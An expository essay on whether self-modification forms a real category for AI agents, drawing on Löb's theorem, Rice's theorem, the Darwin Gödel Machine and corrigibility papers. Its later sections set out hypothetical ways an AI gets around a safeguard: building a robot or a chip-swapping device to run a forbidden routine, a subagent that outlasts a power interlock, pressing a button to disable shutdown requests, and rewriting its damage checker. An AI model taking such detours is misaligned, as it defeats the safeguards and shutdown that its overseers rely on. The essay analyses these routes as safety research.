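$$U_1 \text{ runs } V.$$

The table of $U_1$ is fixed and the table of $V$ changes, so $V$ seems to modify itself in a deeper sense than the calculator does. Now insert a second universal machine:

$$U_1 \text{ runs } U_2, \text{ which runs } V.$$

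$V$ goes through the same steps as before, only more slowly. But the machine that $U_1$ imitates is now $U_2$, whose table is fixed. We could go down another level to find the changing table, but someone could then insert a third universal machine. The person who raised this problem didn't see how to make the distinction formal. To apply the test, we first have to choose which level's table counts as the program, and the hardware doesn't determine that choice.

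The boundary between program and memory can also move within a single level. Let $p(m,x)$ be the calculator's answer when its memory holds $m$ and the user types $x$. For each stored number $m$, we can define a program with that number built in:

$$q_m(x)=p(m,x).$$

When the user replaces 5 with 8 in the memory, we can describe the change either as giving new data to the program "add the stored number" or as replacing the program "add 5" with the program "add 8". Under both descriptions, every input gives the same answer. We can also describe the coin AI's note about the third lever in either way, because a planner that consults a list of bad levers behaves exactly like one whose code skips lever three.

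The theory of ideal agents uses the first description for everything. In the AIXI framework, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, each action is a function of all the actions, observations and rewards so far. The function stays the same however much AIXI learns, because learning only lengthens the history that goes into it.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general result of this kind. Lu writes an agent's complete state $s$ as a list of parts, including a solver, a memory, a trainer, an evaluator, and an "improver" that can rewrite the other parts and itself. The agent then develops by

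$$s_{t+1}=T(s_t),$$

where $T$ is a fixed rule for executing whatever programs $s_t$ contains. Since the improver is part of the state, it can change completely while $T$ stays the same. Lu calls the division into parts "descriptive", because the proof needs only some finite encoding of the whole. It follows that a self-rewriting program can't decide any yes-or-no problem that is beyond every fixed program, such as whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt.

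Computability theory therefore gives no reason to treat self-modification as a special kind of change. Rewriting can still be important, though. Lu's example is an agent that keeps a growing table of answers it has worked out. The agent gets faster on more and more questions, but the original program could eventually have answered every question the agent answers.

### Why the calculator has no Löbian obstacle

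One commenter asked how calculators, which don't run into the Löbian obstacle, differ from AIs that do. A calculator never has to approve its own later behaviour, but an AI may have to even if its program never changes. Suppose, for example, that a proof-based coin AI with fixed code is considering whether to leave the levers until tomorrow. It knows that tomorrow it will act only on proofs. To approve the delay, it must prove that those future actions will be good, which requires the step from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem blocks.

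Another commenter in the thread argued that the important feature is an agent's ability to look at itself and expect that new evidence will change its beliefs and lead to better decisions. Such an agent might also notice that it updates its beliefs slightly wrongly and correct the method. Designers usually avoid the issue by building agents that don't reason about how they will change. This distinction separates agents that evaluate their own future changes from those that don't. But an agent that evaluates its future changes has to evaluate learning as well as rewriting, so a designer can't use this distinction to decide which of the agent's changes should face a special rule.

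### Changeable beliefs in a fixed program

The commenter's design, mentioned earlier, builds the line between program and memory into the AI by fixing its thinking and decision algorithms while letting its belief database change. The commenter hoped this would protect an AI "from its own stupidity". If the AI became convinced it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it would be unable to.

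The commenter distinguished making arbitrary calculations from running arbitrary code, which can alter other calculations on the same machine. This was a reply to the objection that a really smart AI must be able to make any calculation, and that this already amounts to unrestricted self-modification. Engineers rely on the same distinction when they run a program in a sandbox, an environment that keeps it from writing to the rest of the computer. But a sandbox limits only where the program can write. If the coin AI comes to believe that a procedure in its database finds the best plans, and its fixed decision algorithm acts on that belief, the procedure becomes its planner. The fixed algorithm then works something like $U_1$, running a program stored in the belief database.

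The commenter listed three requirements for the design. The database must accommodate every type of belief from the start, since nobody can update the thinking algorithm to handle new types. The thinking algorithm must be flexible enough that beliefs can make it very intelligent, but not so flexible that beliefs can lead it to do something terrible. And the goal must stay meaningful however the thinking algorithm behaves. The second requirement is hard to meet, because an algorithm that can adopt any good method it learns about can probably adopt some bad ones. The example of pi has the same difficulty. Beliefs are the part of this AI that can change, so the protection has to come from limits on how the thinking algorithm revises them.

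Even the fixed goal depends on beliefs that can change, as the commenter admitted. Suppose the AI comes to believe that a coin balanced on the rim of the slot is "in the slot". It will now stop as soon as the coin is on the rim, just as it would if it had kept its old beliefs and rewritten its goal as "in the slot or on the rim".

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as altering the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. Similar cases arise under this definition, because ordinary beliefs can govern learning too. If the coin AI decides that its left camera is unreliable, it will learn less from what that camera records.

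### What the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves fixed

People who build self-modifying software have to decide which files it may edit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of a Python program and a foundation model, a large pretrained model that the program calls for help with a task. The agents can edit the program, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but the model is frozen. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it rewrites itself. The new system instead tests each rewrite on programming problems.

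A run starts with one simple agent, which can execute shell commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the resulting child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The agents can't change the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents.

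After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The useful edits included a tool that could replace part of a file instead of all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent wrote modifications. Progress in that version soon tapered off, which suggests that the edits in the main runs had made the agents better at editing.

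The agents modified themselves if we count the program and the model together as the agent. But the model does all the reasoning, and if we count it alone as the agent, it only acquired better tools and instructions. The improvements also helped a different model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting program scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved program scored 59.5 percent.

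Limiting changes to the program, and not the model, was practical for the experiment because training a foundation model is expensive, while people can read changes to Python code and trace them through the archive. Zhang and colleagues expect this limit to change, and suggest that later versions could rewrite the training script and so update the model itself. In other systems, modifying the agent is hard to separate from doing the job. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. A script it writes halfway through could be part of its solution, a note to itself or a new part of the agent.

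The Darwin Gödel Machine has a handcrafted step that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve, and the agents can't edit that step. In a follow-up project, *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed procedure of this kind limits how far a system can improve. Adding a higher-level procedure to improve it would only move the problem up a level, leading to "an infinite regress of meta-levels". They therefore combine the code that solves tasks and the code that makes modifications in a single program that can edit all of itself. Their main experiments still kept the foundation model, the tests and the selection of parents fixed.

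*Hyperagents* also contains evidence that it matters which part of a program changes. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then produced agents for grading mathematics. Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved code for making modifications rather than the evolved code for solving tasks. Both kinds of code are ordinary Python in the same program, so the difference lies in what the code does.

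### Five kinds of change

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides self-modification into five kinds. The examples in the table apply this division to the coin AI.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the system updates what it has learned | It corrects its estimates in smaller steps |
| Representational | Which rules it can express | It can fit curves where it could only fit straight lines |
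| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | It sends camera images directly to the planner |
| Substrate | The machine and memory that run it | It moves to a chip with less memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | It tests every edit twice before accepting it |

Wang and colleagues ask when a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. Suppose the system classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can produce any pattern of yes and no on $d+1$ points. With ten examples and degree nine, the system can always fit the data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh point correctly. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern, here $d+1$.

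If the system raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, each step looks like progress, but the VC dimension can grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that a general guarantee of learning survives self-modification exactly when

$$\mathrm{VC}(\text{all the rules the system could reach})\le K$$

for some finite $K$. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, so a system that loses it may still do well on the data it actually meets.

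This boundary differs from the one between program and memory. A system may rewrite its updating code and still be an ordinary learner because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a procedure that switches from one updating method to another is still a single map from histories to updates. They class adding a retrieval memory as a representational change, even though it looks like mere storage, because it can enlarge the range of rules the system can express.

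Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their five kinds overlap. Architectural changes affect learning only through the rules they make available, so the theory can treat them as representational. Tuning a system's settings is algorithmic if it changes the learning rate, but representational or architectural if it changes the depth of a network. Metacognitive changes bring back the regress. Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept an edit only if it improves results on separate test data and keeps VC dimension under a cap. But an agent that can edit this check may have a reason to weaken it, so the check needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. They don't claim to have solved this.

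### When the system edits its test of identity

The word "self" implies that a system is in some sense still the same system after a change. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens when a system can edit the tests by which it recognises itself. He calls a system self-modifying if its updates can alter features that appear in its description of itself, and *strongly* self-modifying if they can alter the tests behind that description or the process that produces it. The weaker definition covers a good deal of learning. If the coin AI's self-description includes its beliefs about the levers, then learning that a lever sticks counts as self-modification.

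Suppose the coin AI counts a later version as itself if that version gets the coin into the slot in nine trials out of ten. It then replaces this test with one about polishing levers, and becomes an expert polisher that ignores coins. The original AI has survived according to the new test but not the old one.

Perrier represents the problem with operators on the system's states. Let $U$ be the update, $R$ the process that produces a self-description, and $D$ the tests that $R$ uses. If we describe the system after updating it, we get $RUs$ for a starting state $s$. If we describe it first and then apply the update to the description, we get $URs$. The two differ by

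$$RUs-URs=-[U,R]\,s,\qquad\text{where } [U,R]=UR-RU.$$

Perrier proves that when $R$ is built from $D$ and from parts that the update leaves alone, $[U,R]$ is a sum of terms that each contain $[U,D]$. So if the update interferes with the tests, the mismatch spreads to the self-description unless the terms cancel. He concludes that such a system has no unconditional identity, meaning that whether it is still the same system depends on which structure an observer holds fixed. The algebra assumes that an update can act on a description just as it acts on the system. Few real programs would allow this, but the coin example leads to the same conclusion without this assumption.

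He also argues that whatever does the modifying must itself stay unmodified, at least during the change. This doesn't identify a permanent core, because the fixed part can differ from one change to the next. For example, module A can rewrite module B, and B can then rewrite A, so that neither module remains unchanged.

Perrier's own examples show that how we classify a system depends heavily on the level at which we describe it. He lists the Darwin Gödel Machine among systems that keep their benchmarks fixed and so have a stable standard of identity, but later gives it as an example of strong self-modification, at the level of "policies-under-benchmarks". He notes that people settle questions of identity for ordinary software from outside, using version control and institutional records. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does this by recording which agent descended from which, regardless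 of what the agents' code contains.

### Choosing a line for a purpose

Engineers often want to distinguish changes they can easily reverse from changes they can't. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) sorts the changeable parts of an AI agent by how easily people can inspect and restore them. A text file in which the agent describes its own character is easy to read and restore. Stored memories are readable, but their effects are harder to predict. Changes to a model's weights are hard to interpret. Tallam compares editing the file to changing an instruction, and editing the weights to changing the instruction's interpreter.

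Tallam tested what happens when someone restores only the file. The original file told an agent to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive. With the edited file in place, the agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then put the original file back but kept the memories. On a scale of decisiveness, the agent had scored 2.0 with the original file and 7.0 with the edited one. After the restoration it scored 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

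$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

The experiment was small, with five tasks and one language model judging another's answers. It also had no control in which an agent with the original file met the same users, so the memories might have made any agent more decisive. Either way, the stored memories kept most of the change in place after the visible instruction was restored. An engineer who treated the file as the program and the memories as mere learning would have overlooked them when trying to reverse the change.

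The line can be drawn differently for other purposes. Someone who wants proofs about the coin AI can draw it around the code that sends commands to the motors. Someone comparing successive versions of an agent should keep the benchmark out of the agent's reach, because otherwise a rising score may only mean that the test got easier. For reliable learning, a cap on the VC dimension matters more than whether a change affects code or memory. Each of these lines can be exact enough to enforce on a given machine, but none marks a difference in kind, because changes on either side can alter behaviour in the same way. A programmer can turn a memory into code, and an interpreter can run code that it stores as data.

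Formal models can avoid the difficulty by assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and leaves how an agent could learn this to future work. An AI in a room has to predict how an action will change its own later choices, just as it has to predict where the coin will land.

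## Why does a category written in code miss cases such as another computer?

The line between program and memory runs through a single machine, but an AI can also add hardware to itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an AI that buys a processor and connects it. In the shop, the processor is an outside object, like the levers and the coin. Once the AI uses it to plan, a fault in the processor is a fault in the AI's own thinking. An AI with a split criterion needs a rule for when the processor becomes part of the AI.

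In the simple version of that criterion, good odds are enough for an outside action, but a change to the AI itself needs a proof. The coin AI orders the processor, unpacks it with its arm, pushes it into a socket, turns on the power, loads a program onto it and lets its planner use the results. The programmer could put the border between outside actions and changes to the AI at any of these steps. If the border is at the socket, the AI needs a proof about a chip that isn't running anything yet. If it is at the planner's first use of the results, the AI can run any program on the chip before then, as long as the odds look good.

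The AI also chooses whole plans, and a plan such as "buy a processor and install it" starts outside the border and ends inside. If the AI looks for a proof only just before installing the processor, it may buy one it can't use. If the stricter rule covers the whole plan, the AI needs a proof before it can take even a preparatory step, such as clearing a table for the parcel. A dualistic model has such a border built in, but someone has to write one for a physical machine.

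A computer that the AI has taken over is harder to classify. Suppose the coin AI gains control of a machine in another building and runs a program on it. Nobody plugs anything in, so there is no moment like the one at the socket. The owner still uses the machine for bookkeeping and might switch it off tomorrow. The program might only work out the order in which to pull the levers, or it might be an improved version of the AI's own planner, whose decisions the AI then carries out. In the second case, a new program decides what the levers do, although every file on the AI's first computer is unchanged.

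A commenter on the post *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* describes self-modification as just "running a program that looks like yourself, with some changes", and points out that an AI could do this by paying for time on someone else's computer. The owner cares whether the AI rented the computer or took it over, but the same program makes the same decisions either way.

### Four definitions and five cases

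The programmer has to write a test for "part of me or an agent I made". Suppose the special rule is meant to apply whenever the AI changes or creates something that will make decisions for it. The rule should then apply in all five cases in the table. The table shows how four possible definitions handle them.

| Case | These memory addresses | Any copy of this code | Anything I control | Anything that pursues my goal |
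|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI edits its own source code | Covered | Missed, because the new code isn't a copy | Covered | Missed if the edit changes the goal |
| It installs a bought processor to plan with | Missed | Missed until a copy runs on it | Covered | Missed, because a bare chip has no goal |
| It runs an improved planner on a taken-over computer | Missed | Missed, because the planner has changed | Covered while the connection lasts | Covered if the planner keeps the goal |
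| It builds a separate robot | Missed | Covered only if the robot runs an exact copy | Missed once the robot acts on its own | Covered if the robot has the same goal |
| It asks a person to edit its code | Depends on what the rule monitors | Missed | Unclear, because a request may not be control | Covered only if the person shares the goal |

The most exact test is a list of the memory addresses that hold the AI's program, where an address is the number of a storage cell. Any write to a listed address counts as an internal change. But if a new processor is added, its memory isn't on the list, and a rule that automatically adds any attached memory has to define "attached". A second computer also makes the addresses ambiguous, because address 5,000 refers to a different cell on each machine. Even on one machine, the AI can run code stored outside the listed addresses, and that code may alter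 the contents of the listed ones.

This definition also has a problem when a person makes the edit. If the rule monitors only the AI's own write instructions, it treats a request to a programmer as ordinary speech, even if the programmer then changes the listed cells. If the rule instead reacted to any change in those cells, it would also react to repairs that the AI had nothing to do with. It would react too late as well, because a decision rule has to classify the request before the AI makes it.

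*Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, an essay on what "recursive" means, describes two AIs that can't modify themselves but can modify each other. The essay compares them to two functions, $f$ and $g$, that form a loop by calling each other, though neither calls itself. The first AI might improve the second to get help with one task, and the second might improve the first for a different task. Both keep getting better, roughly as if each were improving itself, but neither ever writes to its own addresses.

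A comment under the essay proposes that agent X has modified itself into agent Y if Y has the same hardware resources that X had. The aim is to distinguish self-modification from emulation, since a human with enough paper can work through any program by hand without becoming that program. But buying a processor adds to the AI's hardware, so this definition excludes the example we started with.

The discussion also contains a measure of degree, the "emulation penalty":

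$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\text{time the AI needs to emulate a program}}{\text{time the program takes when run directly on the AI's machine}}$$

The largest value over all programs indicates how far the AI is from being able to turn itself into any other agent. An AI that can write and run machine-level code has a penalty of 1, while one that has to use paper tape has a penalty in the billions. Suppose the coin AI can't change its own code and emulates other programs a thousand times more slowly than its machine could run them. If it obtains a second computer of the same kind, it can run those programs there at full speed. Its penalty then falls to about 1, even though its own code hasn't changed. The measure reflects the second computer, which the address list misses. But the measure is a sliding scale, so the programmer would still have to choose a value at which the rule changes.

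If the category is defined as any copy of the AI's code, it covers an exact copy on the taken-over computer or in the robot. It also covers a backup that nobody ever runs. But it misses the most basic case, an edited version of the program, because that is not a copy of the old one. The programmer could allow small differences, but renaming every variable changes a lot of text and no behaviour, while deleting one "not" might reverse the goal. The programmer would have to test whether the new code *does* the same thing as the old.

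A definition based on control handles the processor and the taken-over computer better, because it concerns influence instead of location or text. But the AI also controls its levers and its arm, and pulling a lever was supposed to be the standard example of an outside action. The definition also fails for the robot. The better the robot acts on its own, the less the AI controls it, so the definition stops covering it as it becomes a capable successor. The AI's control over a person who does what it asks nine times out of ten is somewhere between its control over the lever and its control over the robot.

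The last definition comes closest to the ordinary idea of an agent working for the AI. It covers the robot and the planner on the second computer wherever they are, as long as their goal is to get the coin into the slot. But if the AI edits its own program to pursue polished levers instead, the edited program no longer has the AI's goal, so the special rule doesn't cover the edit, even though protecting the goal was one of the main reasons for the rule. The definition also includes a stranger who happens to have the same goal, even if the AI neither made nor controls that stranger.

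Combining the definitions doesn't remove these problems. If satisfying any one of them is enough, the levers and the stranger are both in the category. If a thing must satisfy all four, even the AI's own edited program is excluded. The programmer can add exceptions, such as "things I control, but not levers", but each exception covers only a case that someone has already thought of. The four failures suggest a trade-off, though they don't prove that a fifth definition would fail. The tests that are easy to run check addresses or text, but the programmer cares about what a program will do.

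### What a program can decide about other programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on how a program responds to its inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies Rice's theorem to AI safety, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can decide by counting them. A checker can also check addresses and exact copies.

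Rice's argument is short enough to give for the coin. Suppose a checker always stops and always says correctly whether a program pursues the coin. Let $q$ be a program that does. For any machine $M$ and input $w$, we can write a new program $p$ with two instructions:

1. Run $M$ on $w$ and ignore the result.
2. Then behave like $q$.

If $M$ eventually halts, $p$ moves on to its second instruction and pursues the coin. If $M$ runs forever, $p$ never does anything to the coin. Therefore

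$$p\text{ pursues the coin}\iff M\text{ halts on }w.$$

We could use the checker on $p$ to determine whether $M$ halts, for any machine and any input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this. If one could, we could write a program that reads another program's code, uses the procedure to determine whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, this program would halt if and only if it didn't halt.

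The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to coins. (If a program that does nothing has the property in question, we let $q$ be a program that lacks it.) So the theorem also rules out general tests for "does the same thing as my code" and "will always obey my commands", which the definitions based on copying and control would need.

The theorem does allow tests that work on some programs. A program that prints the number 7 and stops plainly isn't pursuing a coin. Real computers are also finite, so a checker could in principle run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines rules that concern only a program's first $T$ steps. A checker can always decide such a rule, but a checker that is never wrong must spend essentially all $T$ steps on some programs, which is impractical when $T$ is large.

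Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that keeps the safe closed. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. The safe stays closed if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

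Such programs seem to be rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. Pérez-Acle concludes from simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and some designed to defeat the checker, that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is more encouraging for an AI that writes its own robot's program, which it has no reason to make hard to check, than for an AI that has to classify programs written by others.

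An AI can also avoid needing a general test by restricting itself to programs that it understands. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this argument about AI safety in general. It shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given standard, but argues that people can build AI systems with guarantees from the start. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper that takes this approach needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may decide the remaining programs either way. The list will be incomplete, because any correct list that takes $n$ bits to describe leaves out some harmless program about $n$ bits long.

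*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that people are unlikely to have such a choice in practice. It uses attendance at AI conferences to estimate that the first general AI has at most about a 9 percent chance of being designed for safety from the beginning. It concludes that people have about a 91 percent chance of facing an arbitrary AI from among those easiest to produce. But conference attendance is weak evidence about who will build a particular system, and a system built without much concern for safety isn't a random program.

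The objection is stronger for programs the AI encounters than for those it writes. The taken-over computer already runs its owner's software, and the person who edits the code isn't on any list of approved minds. An AI that builds only what it understands can therefore recognise many of the agents it made, but it has no similar method for agents in general. It may also have to reject a very capable successor, such as a trained neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

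### Reality doesn't tag agents

A test can also run without error and still classify cases in a way the designer didn't intend. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that an AI should model itself as it models other things, because nothing in reality labels agents as distinct from everything else. If good behaviour depends on the AI drawing such a distinction correctly, the AI can't use evidence to check whether it is drawing it as we want. The commenter's example was the distinction between self-modification and creating a successor AI.

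We can make the argument more precise with the taken-over computer. Let $A$ be the line drawn in the code, which puts the computer outside the AI, and let $B$ be the line that the designer had in mind, which puts it inside. The AI can find out which chip the computer contains, what programs it runs and how quickly it responds. All of these facts fit both lines equally well. For any observation $o$ of this kind, $P(o\mid A)=P(o\mid B)$, so Bayes' theorem gives

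$$\frac{P(A\mid o)}{P(B\mid o)}=\frac{P(o\mid A)}{P(o\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Nothing the AI observes gives it more reason to prefer one line over the other. By contrast, if it is unsure whether the network cable is connected, a reply from the other computer is evidence that it is. Fixing the category in code is worse, because the AI then doesn't treat line $B$ as a possibility at all.

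The same problem arises with coins, but to a lesser degree. Reality doesn't label coins either, and observation can't settle whether a coin balanced on the rim is "in the slot" in the designer's sense. But the features of a coin tend to go together. It is round, metallic and of a certain weight, so most sensible definitions of "coin" pick out the same objects in the room, while the four definitions of "part of me" disagreed about every case in the table. The AI also needs some description of its goal, whereas the second category is optional.

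### Learning the category from examples

The designer could supply the missing evidence by giving the AI thousands of examples, each with a verdict on whether the thing is part of the AI. The AI would learn the category from these and assign a probability to each new case. This is a good answer to the argument from evidence, because lines $A$ and $B$ give different predictions about whether the designer will say that a particular computer is part of the AI, so each verdict can favour one line over the other.

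How much the AI learns depends on which cases the designer includes. All four definitions include the program the AI is currently running and exclude a rock in the garden, so verdicts on such cases, however many, don't help the AI tell which definition is right. The definitions disagree only on unusual cases, so the designer has to think of those in advance or be available when they come up. Sometimes the designer won't have an answer. If they have never considered whether renting a computer for an hour makes it part of the AI, they may have no existing intention for the AI to discover, and their verdict may depend on the wording of the question.

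The AI also has to turn its probability into a choice between two rules. Suppose it applies the stricter rule to anything that has at least a 50 percent chance of being part of itself, and it estimates that chance at 49 percent for the second computer. Running the new planner there then counts as an outside action, which requires only a good chance of success. The AI estimates a 99 percent chance of success with the new planner and 60 percent with the old one, so it runs the new one. Then the designer gives a verdict on some other case, and the AI raises its 49 percent estimate to 51. Running the new planner now requires a proof, which the AI doesn't have, so it goes back to the old one. By its own estimates, its chance of success has fallen by 39 percentage points, although neither computer has changed. If the designer had good reason to require a proof, the AI's mistake was running the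 new planner without one earlier.

The AI could be more cautious by using a lower threshold, such as demanding a proof whenever the chance that something is part of itself exceeds 1 percent. But then almost every action involving a computer would need a proof, and the split criterion would become a single strict criterion for most of what the AI does.

The designer could instead let the standard rise gradually, so that the AI accepts less risk the more likely something is to be part of itself. This removes the sudden jump but leaves open why the acceptable risk should depend on membership in the category at all. Presumably, the designer worries that a faulty planner can do more harm than a faulty lever, and that nobody may be able to undo it. But the AI could directly estimate the harm and the chance of undoing it, and it isn't clear what the probability of being "part of me" would then add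 to the decision.

### The same facts under one rule

An AI with a naturalistic criterion makes those estimates without first deciding what is part of itself. It still faces most of the questions that made the cases difficult, such as whether the second computer will stay connected, whether the planner there still pursues the coin, and whether the person will make the edit it asked for or a different one. Rice's theorem applies to this AI too, so it can't work out what every possible program will do. But it can treat a program it doesn't understand as a risky bet and revise its estimate when it gets new evidence.

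The AI's decisions also depend on these facts in a smoother way. Let $r$ be the probability that the connection to the second computer holds. Suppose the new planner has a 95 percent chance of success if it does and a 40 percent chance if it breaks, while the old planner has a 90 percent chance either way. The two planners are equally good when

$$0.95\,r+0.40\,(1-r)=0.90,$$

which gives $r\approx 0.91$. The AI's choice changes abruptly at this point, as it did at the 50 percent threshold. The difference is that here the options are almost equally good on both sides of the change. If the AI believes that $r$ is 0.92 when it is really 0.90, it picks the wrong planner and loses half a percentage point. In the earlier example, a similarly small change in a probability cost 39 points, because the threshold had no connection to the chance of success.

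Researchers can also state the problem of trust without defining a self. *Seeking Collaborators* asks when one agent will deliberately modify another, which applies whether a planner runs on the original machine or on another computer. The researchers still use the concept of an agent to describe what they are studying, but the AI's decision rule doesn't need to test whether something is an agent.

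A single rule could also be convenient for small changes. A comment defending Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* suggests that an AI might gain a lot from many small self-modifications, and that it would be nicer not to need a special case for them. If the AI checked every change in the same regular way, it would have to recheck only a small part of the earlier work after a small change. For example, after improving the routine for its third lever, the coin AI might have to revise only the steps of its proof that mention that lever.

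But giving up the two labels brings back the Löbian obstacle for an AI that acts only on proofs. If an AI that acts on probabilities is too confident in the new planner, it will run the planner, and no stricter rule will stop it.

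## What happens when actions outside the category face a looser rule?

Even if a perfect definition let the AI's code sort every action correctly into internal changes and actions on the outside world, the two groups would still have different rules. If the AI can reach the same result through either kind of action, it can choose the one with the easier rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument against unequal rules therefore doesn't depend on where the boundary between the groups lies.

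### A way around the stricter rule

Let $G$ again be the statement that the coin ends up in the slot. Let $R$ be the statement that the AI's program stops the arm whenever a person comes within reach. The designer wants every new version of the program to keep this safeguard, so internal changes have a stricter test:

$$\text{outside action: }\ \bar b\to G\qquad\qquad\text{internal change: }\ \bar b\to(G\land R)$$

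The AI then discovers a faster lever routine that never checks for people. It can't install the routine, because $R$ would no longer be true. But it can use the arm to build a robot that runs the same routine. Building a robot is an outside action, and the robot will put the coin in the slot, so the action passes the outside test. The AI could also build a device that opens the AI's case and swaps its memory chip for one containing the forbidden routine. Building the device passes the same test, and the device then installs the routine that the AI couldn't install itself.

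A definition of internal change could include the chip-swapping device, since the device ends up making one, but it would not cover the robot, which leaves the AI's program alone. To cover both, the designer would have to apply the stricter test to every action that eventually results in a running program without the safeguard. The test would then depend on an action's consequences rather than on whether the action belongs to a special class.

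The AI needs no wish to escape the rule. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of success with its present program and would have a 97 percent chance with the faster routine. Building the robot uses up time and lowers that to 95 percent. An AI that lists the permitted plans and picks the one with the best chance will build the robot, even if it has no idea why the direct rewrite is missing from the list. In general, let $p_R$ be the chance of success with the restriction, $p$ the chance without it, and $c$ the cost of the detour. The AI takes the detour when

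$$p-p_R>c.$$

So the restriction is least reliable when it holds the AI back the most. The argument applies only to an AI that ranks plans by their predicted consequences and can build things, alter them or get someone else to do so. A program that can only choose among five lever positions, for example, has no way around the restriction.

An AI has a reason to leave the safeguard out of an agent it builds if the safeguard greatly hinders the AI. If the safeguard hinders it only a little, the AI may just copy itself, since that may be the easiest way to build a capable agent, and the copy would contain the safeguard. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an AI that can't modify its own core but can build a more powerful subagent. The AI would build the subagent to score better on its own reward function, so the subagent probably wouldn't contain the AI's safety interlocks.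 One of these interlocks shuts the AI down if the combined power of the AI and its subagents exceeds a limit. If the AI's plans already exceed the limit, the interlock acts before the subagent is finished. If the total passes the limit only once the subagent is running, the interlock stops the AI but not the subagent.

The same problem can arise without a second agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an AI that moves across a grid towards a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designer forbids the AI from refusing a request, its best plan is to press the button first. The designer could forbid that too, but in a more complex environment nobody can list every way to prevent a request.

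Hudson's solution removes the benefit of the detour. The AI can refuse requests without penalty, and its reward for each action is what it would have expected if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 points if the AI refuses and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting now earns 10.1, and the detour earns at most 9.1. In terms of the inequality, the AI no longer loses anything from the restriction, so any detour that loses points leaves it worse off. Hudson also wants agents that the AI builds to accept correction. To define this, however, Hudson assumes a given set of actions that create agents that don't accept correction, which brings back the special category for building agents.

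### A looser rule for internal changes

The split criterion that avoids the Löbian obstacle is instead looser on internal changes, since they need no proof about the coin. An AI can also use a looser internal rule to get around the stricter outside one. Suppose outside actions must leave the room undamaged, but internal changes don't have to. The AI starts an enormous search for better lever plans and runs its processor at full power all night. No lever moves, but the processor overheats and starts a fire.

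The AI could also rewrite the routine that checks lever commands for damage. If the internal rule doesn't protect that routine, every later lever pull goes unchecked. So a looser internal rule is safe only if each new version of the program keeps the outside test and the program can affect the room only through commands that go through that test. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's split criterion ensures the first condition by requiring that the new program take only provably approved actions, but the second depends on the hardware.

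Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that a split may serve for programs that never change their hardware. The two conditions suggest why. An engineer can measure the heat and radio emissions of fixed hardware once, at full load, and rely on the result through any number of rewrites, but has to repeat the measurements whenever the AI adds a processor or a transmitter. The concession also applies only if the program stays off other computers.

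### A penalty on one agent's power

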